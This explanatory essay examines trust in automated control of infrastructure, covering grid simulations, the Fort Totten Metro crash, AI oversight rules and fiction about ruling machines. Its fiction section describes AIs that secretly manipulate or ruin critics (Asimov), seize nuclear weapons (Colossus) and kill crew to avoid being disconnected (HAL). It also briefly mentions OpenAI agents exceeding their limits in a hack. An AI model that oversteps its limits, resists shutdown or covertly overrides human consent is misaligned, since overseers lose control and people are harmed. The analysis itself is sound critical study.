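A grid operator must also respond to other companies' decisions, which may be made using AI systems she has never seen. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) simulates a grid as a game between operators who generate power and operators who supply it to consumers. Each operator has their own payoff, and all of them lose when supply and demand do not match.

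One operator at a time may change how much power it produces or takes. Its chance of picking an option is proportional to exp(T × u), where u is the option's payoff and T sets how strongly the operator favours better options. It therefore usually chooses well but occasionally badly.

The researchers gave some operators one of four AI capabilities at a time: a wider choice of options, more frequent turns, more reliable communications or a stronger tendency to pick the best option. They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each level of adoption. Only the wider choice caused a decline. When few operators had it, the grid's total payoff rose close to its maximum of about zero. As more operators gained it, more simulations fell towards a much worse state. In the original game, where every operator had the full choice, that state was worth about −4.5 million, and no simulation that settled there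 recovered.

Operators without AI could make only small changes, so their mistakes were small and others could correct them. Operators with AI could choose any option, and a rare bad choice could upset the whole grid. If one AI-assisted turn in 2,000 produces such a mistake, the chance of at least one over 1,000 turns is about 5% when operators with AI take a tenth of the turns, and 36% when they take nine-tenths.

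RAND, which published the research, gives a different reason in an article for general readers. It says that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves. The working paper does not test this, because its model does not represent how well those operators understand anyone else. The model restricts them to options close to their current one, so they could not have offset a large swing even with a perfect explanation of the other operators' moves.

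The simulations are therefore better evidence for limiting how much an AI system can change at once. When the researchers restricted operators with AI to small changes but let them keep their other advantages, the total payoff settled at about −970,000, well above the bad state but below the best results. Tapia and colleagues caution that other algorithms might behave differently, and their model does not include overloaded lines or cascading failures. The paper has not been formally peer reviewed.

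The Dutch rail simulation, in which automatic trains made more work for traffic controllers, is better evidence that automation must also make sense to people who do not use it. Something similar could happen on a power grid if one company's AI system suddenly shifted a large flow of power onto a neighbouring company's lines. The neighbour's operators might suspect a fault or an attack. To respond sensibly, they would need to know that the change was deliberate and how long it would last, but not how the algorithm worked.

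## What do organisations and regulators do when they distrust a control system?

An operator who distrusts a machine can watch it more closely, overrule it or switch it off. Organisations and regulators can go further by withdrawing the system from service, limiting what it may do, having outsiders check it or refusing to deal with a particular supplier. Each option suits a different fear. Withdrawal makes most sense when a system may be dangerous in ways nobody yet understands, while excluding a supplier makes most sense when the worry is about the people behind the equipment. All of these options have drawbacks, and an organisation can accept them for years without removing the original danger.

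### What failed near Fort Totten

On 22 June 2009, a train on the Washington Metro's Red Line ran into the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train, and emergency services took 52 people to hospital. The equipment that should have detected the stationary train had failed, according to the NTSB's official accident report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010).

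Metro's track is divided into sections, each with its own electrical circuit. A train's wheels and axles normally short out the circuit's signal, so the control system treats a section as occupied when the signal disappears. In this section, faulty electronics produced a false signal that resembled the real one, so the system treated the section as empty while a train was standing in it.

The control system keeps trains apart by sending each one a speed command, the highest speed it may travel. The driver of the first train saw his command fall to 0 mph, which stopped the train. He assumed that he was too close to the train ahead and waited for it to move. The train behind him also received a 0 mph command and stopped, but 39 seconds later its command returned to 55 mph. That train was driving itself, so it accelerated. It hit the first train, and the collision cut the power to the track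 48 seconds after the command had returned to 55 mph. Investigators found that someone had pressed the emergency brake button in the driver's cab.

After a crash on the Washington DC Metro, its operator, WMATA, withdrew automatic train operation, and people drove the trains by hand for the next 15 years. However, the failure was in automatic train protection, which detects trains and limits their speed. Automatic operation, which drives trains within those limits, had followed the commands it received. Trains' *Only minor issues reported as DC Metrorail automation returns* confirms that automatic operation turned out not to be at fault.

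### Did manual driving remove the danger?

Manual driving did not repair the circuits. The same speed commands govern trains in manual and automatic modes, and the stationary train was under manual control when the system stopped it. The system would also have allowed someone driving the second train manually to travel at 55 mph.

A manual driver might still have avoided the crash. Someone working the controls is probably more likely to be looking ahead than someone who has spent hours monitoring an automatic train, because of the vigilance problems Bainbridge described. A manual driver might also have accelerated more cautiously. Neither would help much on a curve or in a tunnel if the driver saw the other train only at the last moment. Manual driving therefore offered a second but unreliable chance to prevent a collision after detection had failed.

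In the summer of 2009, that was a good enough reason to withdraw automatic operation. WMATA did not yet know how many other circuits might fail to detect a train, and drivers could watch for trains ahead without relying on the circuits. IEEE Spectrum's *US Safety Board Determines DC Metro Crash Was Failure* notes that the US National Transportation Safety Board found the same fault in some circuits still in use in 2010.

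The remedy was to find the faulty circuits. *NTSB hearing on Ft Totten*, an online forum thread that reproduces the board's findings, describes a test developed after the crash that can detect the fault. The board warned that technicians had to repeat the test periodically, because an unsafe circuit might otherwise go unnoticed for some time.

Testing circuits more often shortens the time that faults go unnoticed, and the benefit is the same whether a person or a machine drives the trains. Suppose ten circuits a year develop the fault at random times. If technicians test every circuit once a year, each fault lasts six months on average before anyone finds it, which adds up to 60 months of faulty detection. With monthly tests, each fault lasts about half a month on average, and the total falls to five months.

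WMATA had received a warning in 2005, four years before the crash, when two pairs of trains nearly collided near Rosslyn station because a circuit failed to detect stopped trains. Archived data later showed that the circuit had been faulty since at least 1988. WMATA developed a better test and issued bulletins requiring technicians to use it, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed after Fort Totten knew about it. If work crews had used the test after their recent work on the Fort Totten circuit, they would have found the fault.

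The NTSB therefore named both the faulty circuit and WMATA's failure to use the test throughout the system as parts of the probable cause. It also found that managers had given little priority to train control malfunctions. WMATA had trusted its detection equipment too much, and then withdrew a different function that depended on it.

### What withdrawal cost, and how automatic driving returned

WMATA's *Rail Operations and Safety Update* estimated that automatic operation would need two fewer trains in service and save up to 2.2 minutes on a trip along the whole Red Line. *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines* (Vantuono, 2025) reports that Red Line trips became eight minutes shorter, but WMATA had also introduced automatic doors and raised train speeds to those in the original design. It had expected all three changes together to save 7.4 minutes, so manual driving probably accounted for less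 than a third of the lost time.

The effect on safety is harder to estimate. WMATA cites a 2022 review by other transit professionals that concluded that automatic operation makes the system safer. Drivers certainly made mistakes. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Red Signal Overrun Events* (2025) counts 42 occasions since January 2021 when a train or maintenance vehicle passed a red signal. The commission's *Automatic Train Protection Safety Event at Addison Road Station* (2025) describes a train that carried passengers in November 2024 with its automatic protection switched off. One driver took it the length of the Blue Line without noticing, and the relief driver also failed to notice for at least part of the return trip. Automatic driving should reduce red signal overruns, but it helps less with protection being left off, since somebody still has to make sure that it is on.

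The safety commission had to agree before automatic operation could return. RF Globalnet (2025) quotes the commission's spokesman as saying that the previous oversight body could raise a problem but had no authority to make WMATA deal with it. The new commission can enforce its decisions. WMATA had to identify and reduce hazards through a safety certification process, which the commission says it oversaw for years. After an in-depth review, the commission agreed on 9 December 2024 to automatic operation on the Red Line. Automatic service began six days later, and Mass Transit's *WMATA to begin first phase of automatic train operation* says a driver would always remain in the cab.

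Trains soon began overrunning their stopping points at stations. The overruns on the first day were as small as a foot and did not affect service, but a larger one can prevent some passengers from getting on or off. WMATA introduced countermeasures on 31 December. WMSC's *ATO Training Inspection* (2025) describes an unannounced visit to a drivers' training class in February, when inspectors checked that the countermeasures were in place. In April, the commission refused to allow automatic operation on other lines because of the overruns, according to WTOP's *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines* (2025). It gave its approval in May, and by 15 June every line had automatic operation again.

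The first decision to allow the system back therefore rested mainly on WMATA's hazard analysis, while later decisions also drew on how the trains had performed on one line. Starting with a single line was sensible, because an organisation that has switched a system off stops learning how well it works. The overruns might have caused much more trouble if all six lines had changed on the same day. But the commission's minutes (WMSC, 2025) show that it approved the higher speeds on the Red Line at the same time, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a problem.

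WMATA said in June 2025 that no train in automatic operation had passed a red signal since the restart. This is encouraging but not yet strong evidence. The 42 earlier cases amount to about five every six months across the whole system, including yards and maintenance vehicles. If a fifth of them had occurred in the type of Red Line service that automatic trains took over, that service would have averaged about one every six months, and more than a third of six-month periods would have had none by chance. WMATA also does not use automatic operation in bad weather, when trains in both directions share one track, or when people are working on the tracks. Drivers still handle some of the most difficult conditions, so a simple comparison would favour automatic operation.

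The withdrawal was warranted in 2009, but its length is harder to justify by the crash alone. *Trains* explains that WMATA was dealing with other safety problems, and an organisation with poor maintenance may have been right to put those first. An organisation can limit the harm from withdrawing a system by deciding at the start what evidence would bring it back. After Fort Totten, the obvious evidence was a long series of circuit tests without faults, since the drivers' performance could not show whether the circuits worked.

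### Letting AI advise but not act

Organisations that fear a system will do harm before anyone can stop it may limit its authority. They still use its analysis, but let it act on the equipment only through a person or within a fixed range of settings.

Data-centre operators seem to favour this arrangement. Several governments now class data centres as critical national infrastructure, and a power or cooling failure can shut one down. In *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2025*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) asked 630 owners and operators which operational decisions they would leave to an adequately trained AI system. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) put the same question to 613 in the 2026 edition.

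| Decisions respondents would leave to AI | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predicting maintenance needs | 70% | 65% |
| Writing procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as cooling settings | 35% | 31% |
| Arranging staff shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Changing the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None | 6% | 9% |

Physical danger explains much of this order, but not all. Fewer respondents would let AI arrange shifts than control cooling, even though a manager can correct a bad shift plan before anyone comes to work. They may have been thinking about fairness to staff, or about who would deal with the complaints. Trust also differed by region and was lowest in North America (Uptime Institute, 2025).

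Analysing alarms may also be less safe than respondents assumed. A system that ranks alarms affects which ones the operator looks at, and if it puts a real emergency at the bottom of the list, she may respond as late as FirstEnergy's operators did. Letting AI adjust a cooling system only within a safe range limits the harm it can do, but ranking alarms has no such limit unless the operator can also see them in their original order.

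Donnellan and colleagues conclude that trust declined for most uses in 2026, but most of the changes are small enough to be chance. Two samples of this size can easily differ by up to about five percentage points on the more popular answers. The change was clearer in a separate question about the benefits of AI, where the share of respondents who expected it to reduce the risk of human error fell from 51% to 40%. The researchers attribute the greater caution to reports of AI mistakes in other businesses and say few organisations have used AI designed for data centres. Respondents were therefore mostly judging systems they had never worked with, and their answers could change quickly once they gain that experience.

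Keeping AI from controlling equipment directly has drawbacks. Software that adjusts cooling can reduce the electricity a data centre uses, but an operator who has to approve every adjustment may be too slow to achieve the same savings. If she approves nearly all of them, she may also stop examining them, and the organisation would then be giving up savings for little protection.

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, recognise when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, disregard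 or reverse its decisions, bring it to a safe stop, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date applies to the uses in Annex III. The critical infrastructure entry in that annex does not mention rail signalling or air traffic control, so the signaller in the earlier examples could not rely on it.

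The power to stop a system is useful only to an operator who knows when to use it, and FirstEnergy's operators did not know that their alarms had failed. Even an operator who knows she tends to over-rely on a system needs another source of information to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Article 14 could encourage designers to provide that source, but a designer might also satisfy its wording with a stop button and a training course. How regulators interpret "effectively" will probably matter more than the list of powers.

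In the United States, the main federal advice is voluntary. In December 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with Australian and other partner agencies, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment. The agencies advise organisations to learn how AI can fail, consider whether a task needs it, test and govern its use, and keep human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. An organisation that decides a simpler controller is enough avoids the expense of overseeing AI.

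### Checks by outsiders

Limits on a system's authority do not help if the organisation is wrong about how the system works or has reasons to hide what it knows. Independent checks address these problems, but they take time and money, and the organisation has to show outsiders information it may prefer to keep secret. They can also create false confidence. WMATA had an outside oversight body before the 2009 crash, but the NTSB judged it ineffective and said it lacked the necessary authority. On paper, WMATA also had a test that could have found the faulty circuit.

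The Metrorail commission's visit to the training class in February 2025 was a better check because its inspectors looked at what people were doing, not only at what WMATA had told them to do. A similar visit to the track technicians before 2009 might have revealed that they had never heard of the new test.

AI systems are harder to check when people don't know where they are used. RAND's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* reports limited knowledge of where UK infrastructure organisations use AI, how much they depend on it and whether they could cope without it. RAND Europe is working with the government's AI Security Institute on a way to monitor this, using detailed evidence from energy and water. According to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, New York State is auditing utilities' use of AI and sees a risk in their "growing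 dependency".

RAND's framework separates how much AI an organisation uses, what could make that use fragile (such as dependence on one supplier or staff losing their skills), and how well the organisation has prepared for a failure. Suppose one water company uses AI at 20 pumping stations, but its staff run each one by hand every month. Another uses AI at only two stations, but they supply most of its customers and none of its staff can still run them without it. A regulator using the framework would focus on the second company, even though it has fewer AI systems and has had no accident, because it could not handle one.

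This would reveal a problem that performance figures don't show. A water company's output may look excellent while its staff are losing the ability to take over, as Bainbridge warned. But the framework still needs accurate answers from the companies, and a company may not realise it has become dependent on a supplier until the supplier is unavailable. A planned day without the AI system would be more convincing than a questionnaire, though it would cost more and carry some risk.

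### Excluding a supplier, or letting one in

Some governments have restricted who can connect to energy equipment, or limited the equipment that companies can buy, because an inspection cannot rule out a harmful software update later.

Lithuania passed a law in November 2024 that blocks remote Chinese access to solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts, according to a Reuters story on undocumented devices in Chinese-made inverters. The US restriction on new foreign-made inverters is broader in that it is not limited to Chinese companies.

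Blocking a manufacturer's remote access to equipment such as inverters is usually cheaper than banning the product, since owners can keep equipment that works. But manufacturers also use that access to fix faults. Without it, the owner needs a trusted company to install updates, or the inverter may keep a flaw that hackers can exploit. A ban on purchases avoids this problem only if the replacement supplier is more secure. It also leaves buyers with fewer suppliers, which can raise prices and make buyers more dependent on each one that remains.

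The 100-kilowatt threshold leaves out most household systems, which seems reasonable for each house alone, but one manufacturer may be able to switch many of them at once. At 10 kilowatts each, 300,000 household inverters would add up to 3 gigawatts, the lower of the earlier estimates of what could cause widespread disruption in Europe. A small country would have far fewer households than that with one brand of inverter, but Europe as a whole may have that many. A law aimed at this danger would need to consider how much power one company can switch, as well as the size of each installation.

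Utilities sometimes have to decide whether to accept help from a supplier they have reason to distrust. In *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense*, Mak (2026) reported for Politico that OpenAI had been meeting US power companies about grid security since 20 July. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke in Colorado Springs to executives from utilities including Duke Energy, Exelon, Southern Company and NextEra Energy. He explained how OpenAI tries to prevent people from using its most advanced models against the grid, and discussed using AI to strengthen the utilities' defences through Daybreak, OpenAI's $1 billion cybersecurity initiative. The meetings took place as more details emerged about the hack that OpenAI's own agents had carried out.

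Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered utilities with few resources the use of its models to review old code, investigate suspicious activity, find and prioritise weaknesses, and develop and test fixes. Axios adds that extra services and training would not solve all the security problems that infrastructure has had for decades.

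A utility has good reason to be wary of OpenAI's offer, because OpenAI would gain from selling protection against a danger its own products have helped to demonstrate, and the July hack showed that its agents could exceed their limits. But refusing the offer would not remove the danger. Axios reports growing fears about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so attackers may soon have similar abilities without OpenAI's involvement. A small utility that cannot afford its own security experts might be safer with help from a company it distrusts than with no help.

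The utility can also accept some of the help without giving the supplier control. OpenAI's models could examine a copy of the code on a separate computer, and engineers from another company could test each correction before anyone installed it. This protects better against a bad correction than against a leak, because an attacker who obtained the copy could use it to find weaknesses. It also takes staff time, which small utilities lack. Mak notes that regulators may also limit how much of the cost of technology utilities can recover from customers. A free trial could therefore attract the utilities least able to check the results.

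### Do these measures restore trust?

In *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic "Remedies" for Trust/Distrust*, Sitkin and Roth (1993) distinguished doubts about whether somebody can reliably do a job from doubts about whether that person shares one's values. Formal rules and procedures can help repair trust in the first case, but they do little in the second and may make the relationship more distant.

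The Washington overruns were a problem of reliability. The safety commission could check whether WMATA's countermeasures were working by seeing whether trains stopped in the right place. A government that fears a foreign manufacturer might one day obey a hostile state would still have that fear if the manufacturer passed every inspection, because it concerns an order the manufacturer might receive later, not the present state of the equipment. Laws that block remote access protect the grid by making it less important whether the manufacturer deserves trust, even though the doubt remains.

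In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that increasingly detailed audits of professionals can increase the suspicion they are meant to reduce. Professionals who must constantly prove their honesty may conclude that nobody trusts them, and may work to satisfy the auditors instead of the people they serve. O'Neill wanted to keep accountability, but in forms that leave room for professional judgement and rely on people competent to judge the work.

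Examples from infrastructure partly support her argument. If an organisation judged signallers by how rarely they overruled Automatic Route Setting, they might leave a bad decision alone to protect their figures. Publishing a count of failures can also increase suspicion. Passengers who read that Metro vehicles had passed 42 red signals may not know whether that is high, and a transit system that counted less carefully would look safer. But her argument should not be taken too far, because the Washington Metro had too little effective oversight before 2009, and as a result nobody found a faulty circuit.

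The strongest reply to both arguments is that a check can be worth having even if it doesn't restore trust. A technician who finds a faulty circuit may prevent a collision, even if passengers never hear about the test or never trust Metro again. In the invented example, monthly tests removed 55 of the 60 months of faulty detection, and that result didn't depend on anyone's trust. Trust still matters if people can refuse to use a safe system. Any passengers who drove instead of taking the train because of the crash probably faced a greater risk.

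Maggetti's *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) takes a position close to this reply. He adopts the term "watchful trust" for trust combined with active oversight, and argues that regulators should promote neither blind trust nor passive distrust. He also discusses a proposal to build distrust into institutions, as democracies do with checks and balances, so that verification happens whether or not anyone suspects a problem. A scheduled inspection is less of an accusation than one prompted by suspicion, which may answer part of O'Neill's objection.

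Maggetti calls distrust of an AI system warranted when the system is untrustworthy, and unwarranted when it is trustworthy. This helps in judging a policy afterwards, but a regulator deciding today doesn't know which case she is in. If she delays a system because the vendor will not let anyone inspect it, and the system later proves sound, her distrust was unwarranted by Maggetti's definition, although it was reasonable on the evidence she had. If her superiors judged her only by the outcome, she would have an incentive to approve systems she could not check.

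He also asks when a machine should be able to question or overrule people. He says AI systems can give more or less weight to what people tell them, which can have effects similar to trust and distrust, though he does not claim that the systems have feelings about their users. Older equipment, such as the railway interlocking, already restricts people by fixed rules, and Metro's automatic protection can stop a train that its driver would have kept moving.

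Maggetti explores the question through imagined versions of two real events, the Soviet false alarm of 1983 and the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. The Chernobyl operators had disabled safety systems during a test, and a machine that could block them from continuing might have prevented the explosion. But in 1983, a machine with the authority to overrule Petrov might have reported five missiles that did not exist. The more power a machine has to correct human mistakes, the more damage its own mistakes can do. A person who can switch it off can also do so for a bad reason.

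A railway interlocking largely avoids this dilemma because it can only refuse a route, and a refusal usually leaves the train standing safely at a signal. Machines are easier to trust with a veto where stopping is safe. On a power grid, stopping is often unsafe because a blocked action may leave a line to overheat. A regulator there would have to compare the harm from a wrong refusal with the harm from a wrong command, even if the system had a certificate and a stop button.

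## How has fiction portrayed machines that control essential systems?

Novelists and film-makers imagined machines that could overrule people long before Maggetti did. Their characters depend on a machine for food, air, work or protection from nuclear attack, and have to decide whether to trust it. These stories can't show how real machines behave, because an author can make a machine as reliable or as dangerous as the plot requires. But an author can tell readers whether the characters judged the machine correctly, while real operators may never find out whether they judged theirs correctly.

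### Asimov's Machines and their small errors

In Asimov's *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), a short story set in 2052, four huge computers called the Machines manage the world economy, one for each region. They only give advice, but people follow it because it has ended war, famine and unemployment. People also think they know the Machines' purpose. Like Asimov's other robots, the Machines must obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm.

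Then small things go wrong. A steel company makes 20,000 tons too much, a Mexican canal falls two months behind, and a food plant in China lays off workers. In the Eastern Region, waste has risen about a hundredfold, from about a thousandth of 1% of output to nearly a tenth of 1%, though it still costs very little. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, worries less about the losses than about the possibility that the Machines can fail, because people may then abandon them and the wars may come back.

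Byerley looks for the cause by elimination. The research director at U.S. Robots, the company that built the Machines, tells him that their circuits cannot be at fault, but also that no human could check them. Mathematicians designed a computer that helped to design a more complicated one, and the Machines came after ten such steps. A regional official then rules out false data, because a Machine rejects any figure that conflicts with the rest of its data. Byerley concludes that people must be ignoring the Machines' advice. Several of those involved in the failures belong to the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who resent the Machines, and Byerley plans to outlaw the society.

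Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist at U.S. Robots, tells him this will not work, because a Machine takes disobedience into account. If an executive always makes 10% more steel than the Machine advises, it can advise 91 tons when 100 are needed. An operator in the milk plant could correct for a pump with a constant error in the same way.

Calvin believes the errors are deliberate. The Machines have extended the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole, and decided that humanity would suffer most from losing them. They are therefore moving their opponents out of positions of influence, with as little harm as possible. One factory owner loses his plant to a competitor and takes a job there as an engineer. The engineer in charge of the canal loses his position after a cave-in that kills nobody.

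Asimov thus treats a machine's competence and benevolence as separate from the consent of the people it governs. If Calvin is right, the Machines are more competent than Byerley feared, since even their apparent errors were deliberate. They are also benevolent, at least by their own standard. But people agreed only to follow economic advice, and nobody agreed to let a computer secretly ruin its critics' careers. Byerley sees that the Society is therefore right about the main point, that humanity has lost its say in its own future.

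Calvin replies that humanity never had a say, because climate, war and economic forces it didn't understand had always controlled it. This is a weak answer, because people can study a drought and prepare for the next one, while the Machines hide what they are doing and work against those who resist them. Calvin also admits that the Machines may be leading people towards a farming society, a rigid caste system or anarchy without telling them. Someone could accept that a computer can find the best way to reach a goal and still object to its choosing the goal.

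The story also gives readers little reason to be sure that Calvin is right. According to an essay on Asimov in Deseret News (2026), the errors affect some people and companies more than others. That pattern fits Calvin's theory, but it fits Byerley's equally well, because members of the Society might be the people most likely to ignore the Machines' advice. The best test would be to compare what a Machine advised with what each person did. The canal engineer insisted that he had followed the Machine faithfully and that its answer had changed when others checked it later. A saved copy of the first answer could have settled the matter, but nobody asks for one, and the official who describes the case cannot find his papers on it.

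When Byerley's staff ask a Machine to explain the steel error, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin takes this as further support for her theory, since an explanation would make people unhappy. On her theory, even bad results show that the Machines are working, only in secret. Her trust is the reverse of corrosive distrust, because no evidence Byerley could obtain would reduce it.

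Neither of them considers that somebody at U.S. Robots might have influenced the Machines. The Society grew out of a movement that had kept U.S. Robots from using its robots on Earth, so the errors are hurting the company's opponents. The company's own staff then tell the government that nothing is wrong and that nobody can check. A real regulator would at least ask whether somebody at the company was responsible. Asimov probably did not intend this reading, since Calvin is the heroine of the stories, but nothing in the plot rules it out.

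### A machine that nobody can mend

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) describes a machine that supplies air, light, food, medicine and conversation to people who live alone in underground rooms all over the world. The Machine has no hidden plan, and people trust it because it has always met their needs. In time they worship it. One of them, Vashti, kisses its instruction book and laughs at her son Kuno when he warns her that the Machine is stopping. It does stop, and almost everyone underground dies.

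The collapse takes years. The people who understood the whole Machine have died, and each of their successors knows only one part. The authorities also abolish respirators, which people need to visit the surface, so nobody can practise living without the Machine. Forster imagined a whole population that had lost its skills through lack of practice, the same problem Bainbridge worried about in operators.

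When faults appear in Forster's Machine, people get used to them. Vashti hears gasping sighs in her music. She complains, and tells a friend that the music gets worse every time she summons it. Nobody repairs it, and she eventually comes to regard the sighs as part of the melody. Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster's 'The Machine Stops'* (2021) connects this with people's earlier habit of accepting whatever is "good enough".

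In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", a committee promises to forward Vashti's complaint to a higher one but refuses to tell her whether anyone else has complained. People mention faults to their friends, but they cannot find out how many complaints the committee has received. Before the 2003 North American blackout, calls from neighbouring companies could have shown FirstEnergy's operators that their alarms had failed. Forster's committees make it harder for people to combine their reports in that way.

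People become suspicious only when the beds fail to appear. They wrongly decide that somebody is meddling with the Machine and call for his death, when in fact the equipment that repairs the Machine has broken down. The authorities eventually ask the people of Sumatra to learn how the central power station in France works.

A society can also have this kind of discipline without handing control to a machine. In Yevgeny Zamyatin's Russian novel *We*, written in 1920, people live by a common timetable under a human ruler called the Benefactor. Aberystwyth University describes it as a satire on a society that reduces every aspect of life to mechanical precision. Unlike Forster's characters, who could in principle blame a failing machine for their condition, Zamyatin's are governed by other people throughout. His novel is therefore a useful warning against assuming that putting a human in charge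 protects anyone's freedom.

### Colossus, HAL and the war computer

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear weapons. Everyone knows the computer is meant to prevent war. In the film, the president trusts it because it has no fear, hatred or temper. Its designers have sealed it inside a mountain so nobody can interfere with it.

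Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar computer and demands a connection to it. The two computers take control of both countries' missiles and threaten to use them unless people obey. The president was right that Colossus would not act out of anger, and it still tries to prevent war, but nobody had ruled out conquering the world as a way to do that. The barriers meant to keep saboteurs out also stop the designers from correcting their mistake. Like Asimov's Machines, Colossus governs without consent, but openly and by force.

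In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a computer called HAL runs almost everything on a spacecraft bound for Jupiter, including the life support of three crew members in hibernation. The two astronauts who are awake trust HAL because computers of its type have a perfect record. HAL predicts that part of the ship's antenna will fail, but the astronauts find nothing wrong with the part, and an identical computer on Earth disagrees with HAL.

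This is good evidence of a fault, and the astronauts sensibly discuss disconnecting HAL. But HAL finds out by reading their lips, and kills one of them and the three crew members in hibernation. The survivor disconnects HAL and then learns from a recorded message that HAL had known the real purpose of the mission, which officials had kept from the two astronauts. The film does not explain exactly why HAL went wrong. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, which he wrote alongside the film, HAL could not reconcile its basic task of giving accurate information with an order to keep the mission's purpose secret.

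The astronauts were therefore right to distrust HAL but could not have known the reason, because people who were not on board had withheld it. Similarly, the 737 MAX pilots could tell that something was wrong with the controls but had not heard of the function responsible, because people on the ground had withheld that information.

*WarGames* (1983) begins with a drill in which many US missile officers refuse to launch. The military replaces them with a computer that plays war games to find the best strategy. A teenager connects to it by telephone, thinking it belongs to a games company, and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer shows a simulated Soviet attack on the screens at the military's command centre and tries to win by launching real missiles.

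The computer does not distinguish between a game and a war, and it has no hostile aim. The officers at first believe their screens, but the computer's designer persuades the general to wait, and bases answer the telephone after the screens show them destroyed. Petrov faced a similar decision in September 1983, a few months after the film came out, but he had no missile base he could call to check. The film also gives a reason to keep people involved. The military had treated the officers' refusal to launch as a defect, yet such a refusal could have stopped an attack based on a false alarm.

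In WarGames, the general does not retaliate because he distrusts the attack shown on his screens, but the computer keeps searching for the launch codes. It gives up only after playing noughts and crosses against itself and learning that some games have no winner. The ending is satisfying, but an engineer could not rely on it as a safeguard, because the world survives only if the computer learns the right lesson in time.

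### Why people trust the Culture's Minds

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels are the best-known stories in which people seem right to let machines rule them. The Culture is a civilisation of some 30 trillion people spread across the galaxy. Powerful AIs called Minds run its starships and many of its artificial worlds. Its people live for three or four centuries without hunger, disease or the need to work.

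In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks gave several reasons why this arrangement might last. AIs design each new AI to enjoy existing and to want to understand the universe. Material goods are so plentiful that a Mind would gain nothing by exploiting people. The few AIs that turn out badly must choose between redesign, a smaller role and exile. Each of the largest ships holds all of the Culture's knowledge and can do anything the rest of the Culture can, so one failure could not destroy everything the way it does in Forster's story.

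People in the Culture also have more opportunity to consent than Asimov's characters. They know that the Minds run things. Anyone can call a vote on any issue, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. People can leave, although they lose access to the Culture's technology. Leaving is a real choice because, as Jacobs (2009) explains, the Culture is only one of many civilisations in the books.

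But a machine usually carries out and monitors the result of each vote. If a Mind misreported a result, people would probably need another Mind to discover it. Banks admitted that votes count for less on a starship, though even the most arrogant Minds at least pretend to listen to their guests. He described humans' status there as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

Some readers think this makes the Culture a benevolent prison. In *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, BorisTheBrave (2025) argues that the Minds' control is absolute and that human secret agents serve no real purpose, because the Minds could build better ones. Sci Phi Journal's *Why the Culture Wins* (2017) is more admiring, and credits Banks with working out how technology would change society. It gives the example of the drone that follows a serious criminal everywhere, which removes the need for courts and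 prisons. The criminal cannot refuse the drone, which is hard to reconcile with Banks's claim that nothing in the Culture is compulsory.

The novel *Excession* (1996) is the hardest test of trust in the Minds. According to Fetlińska, a group of Minds seeks an excuse for war with the Affront, a brutal species, because they think ending its cruelty is morally necessary. She quotes the scholar David Pattie, who observes that the main plot takes place over the humans' heads. In the Culture's earlier war against the Idirans, ships and habitats voted on whether to fight, and those that disagreed left. The Minds in *Excession* bypass that kind of consent for a cause they believe is good, much as Asimov's Machines do.

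On the whole, Banks's characters are right to trust the Minds with their safety and comfort, but less clearly right to trust them with decisions about war. No present infrastructure meets the conditions that justify their trust. A company that sells grid software has competitors, shareholders and a government that can give it orders, so it may have something to gain from acting against its customers.

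### What the plots leave out

A fault in one of these stories is nearly always a clue to something larger. HAL's mistaken prediction is traced to a secret order, and the surplus steel to a plan for humanity. Readers can reasonably expect this, because an author has little reason to mention a fault that doesn't matter. Operators can't expect the same of real faults, such as the failure of FirstEnergy's alarms, which wasn't part of any plan.

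Maintenance is also rare in these plots, though Forster made it central. The Fort Totten accident would be hard to film in the style of *WarGames* because its causes included a faulty circuit and a neglected test, and the train control system never turned against anyone.

Another Asimov story, "The Machine That Won the War" (1961), portrays a more ordinary kind of failure. Three officials celebrate a war victory that everyone credits to a giant computer called Multivac. The chief programmer then confesses that he invented some of the data because the reports he received were unreliable. The man who interpreted the results had altered them because Multivac was in poor repair. The director had not trusted those results either, and made his decisions by tossing a coin. Each man had good reason for his distrust, but they all kept it secret, so nobody repaired the computer or corrected the reports.

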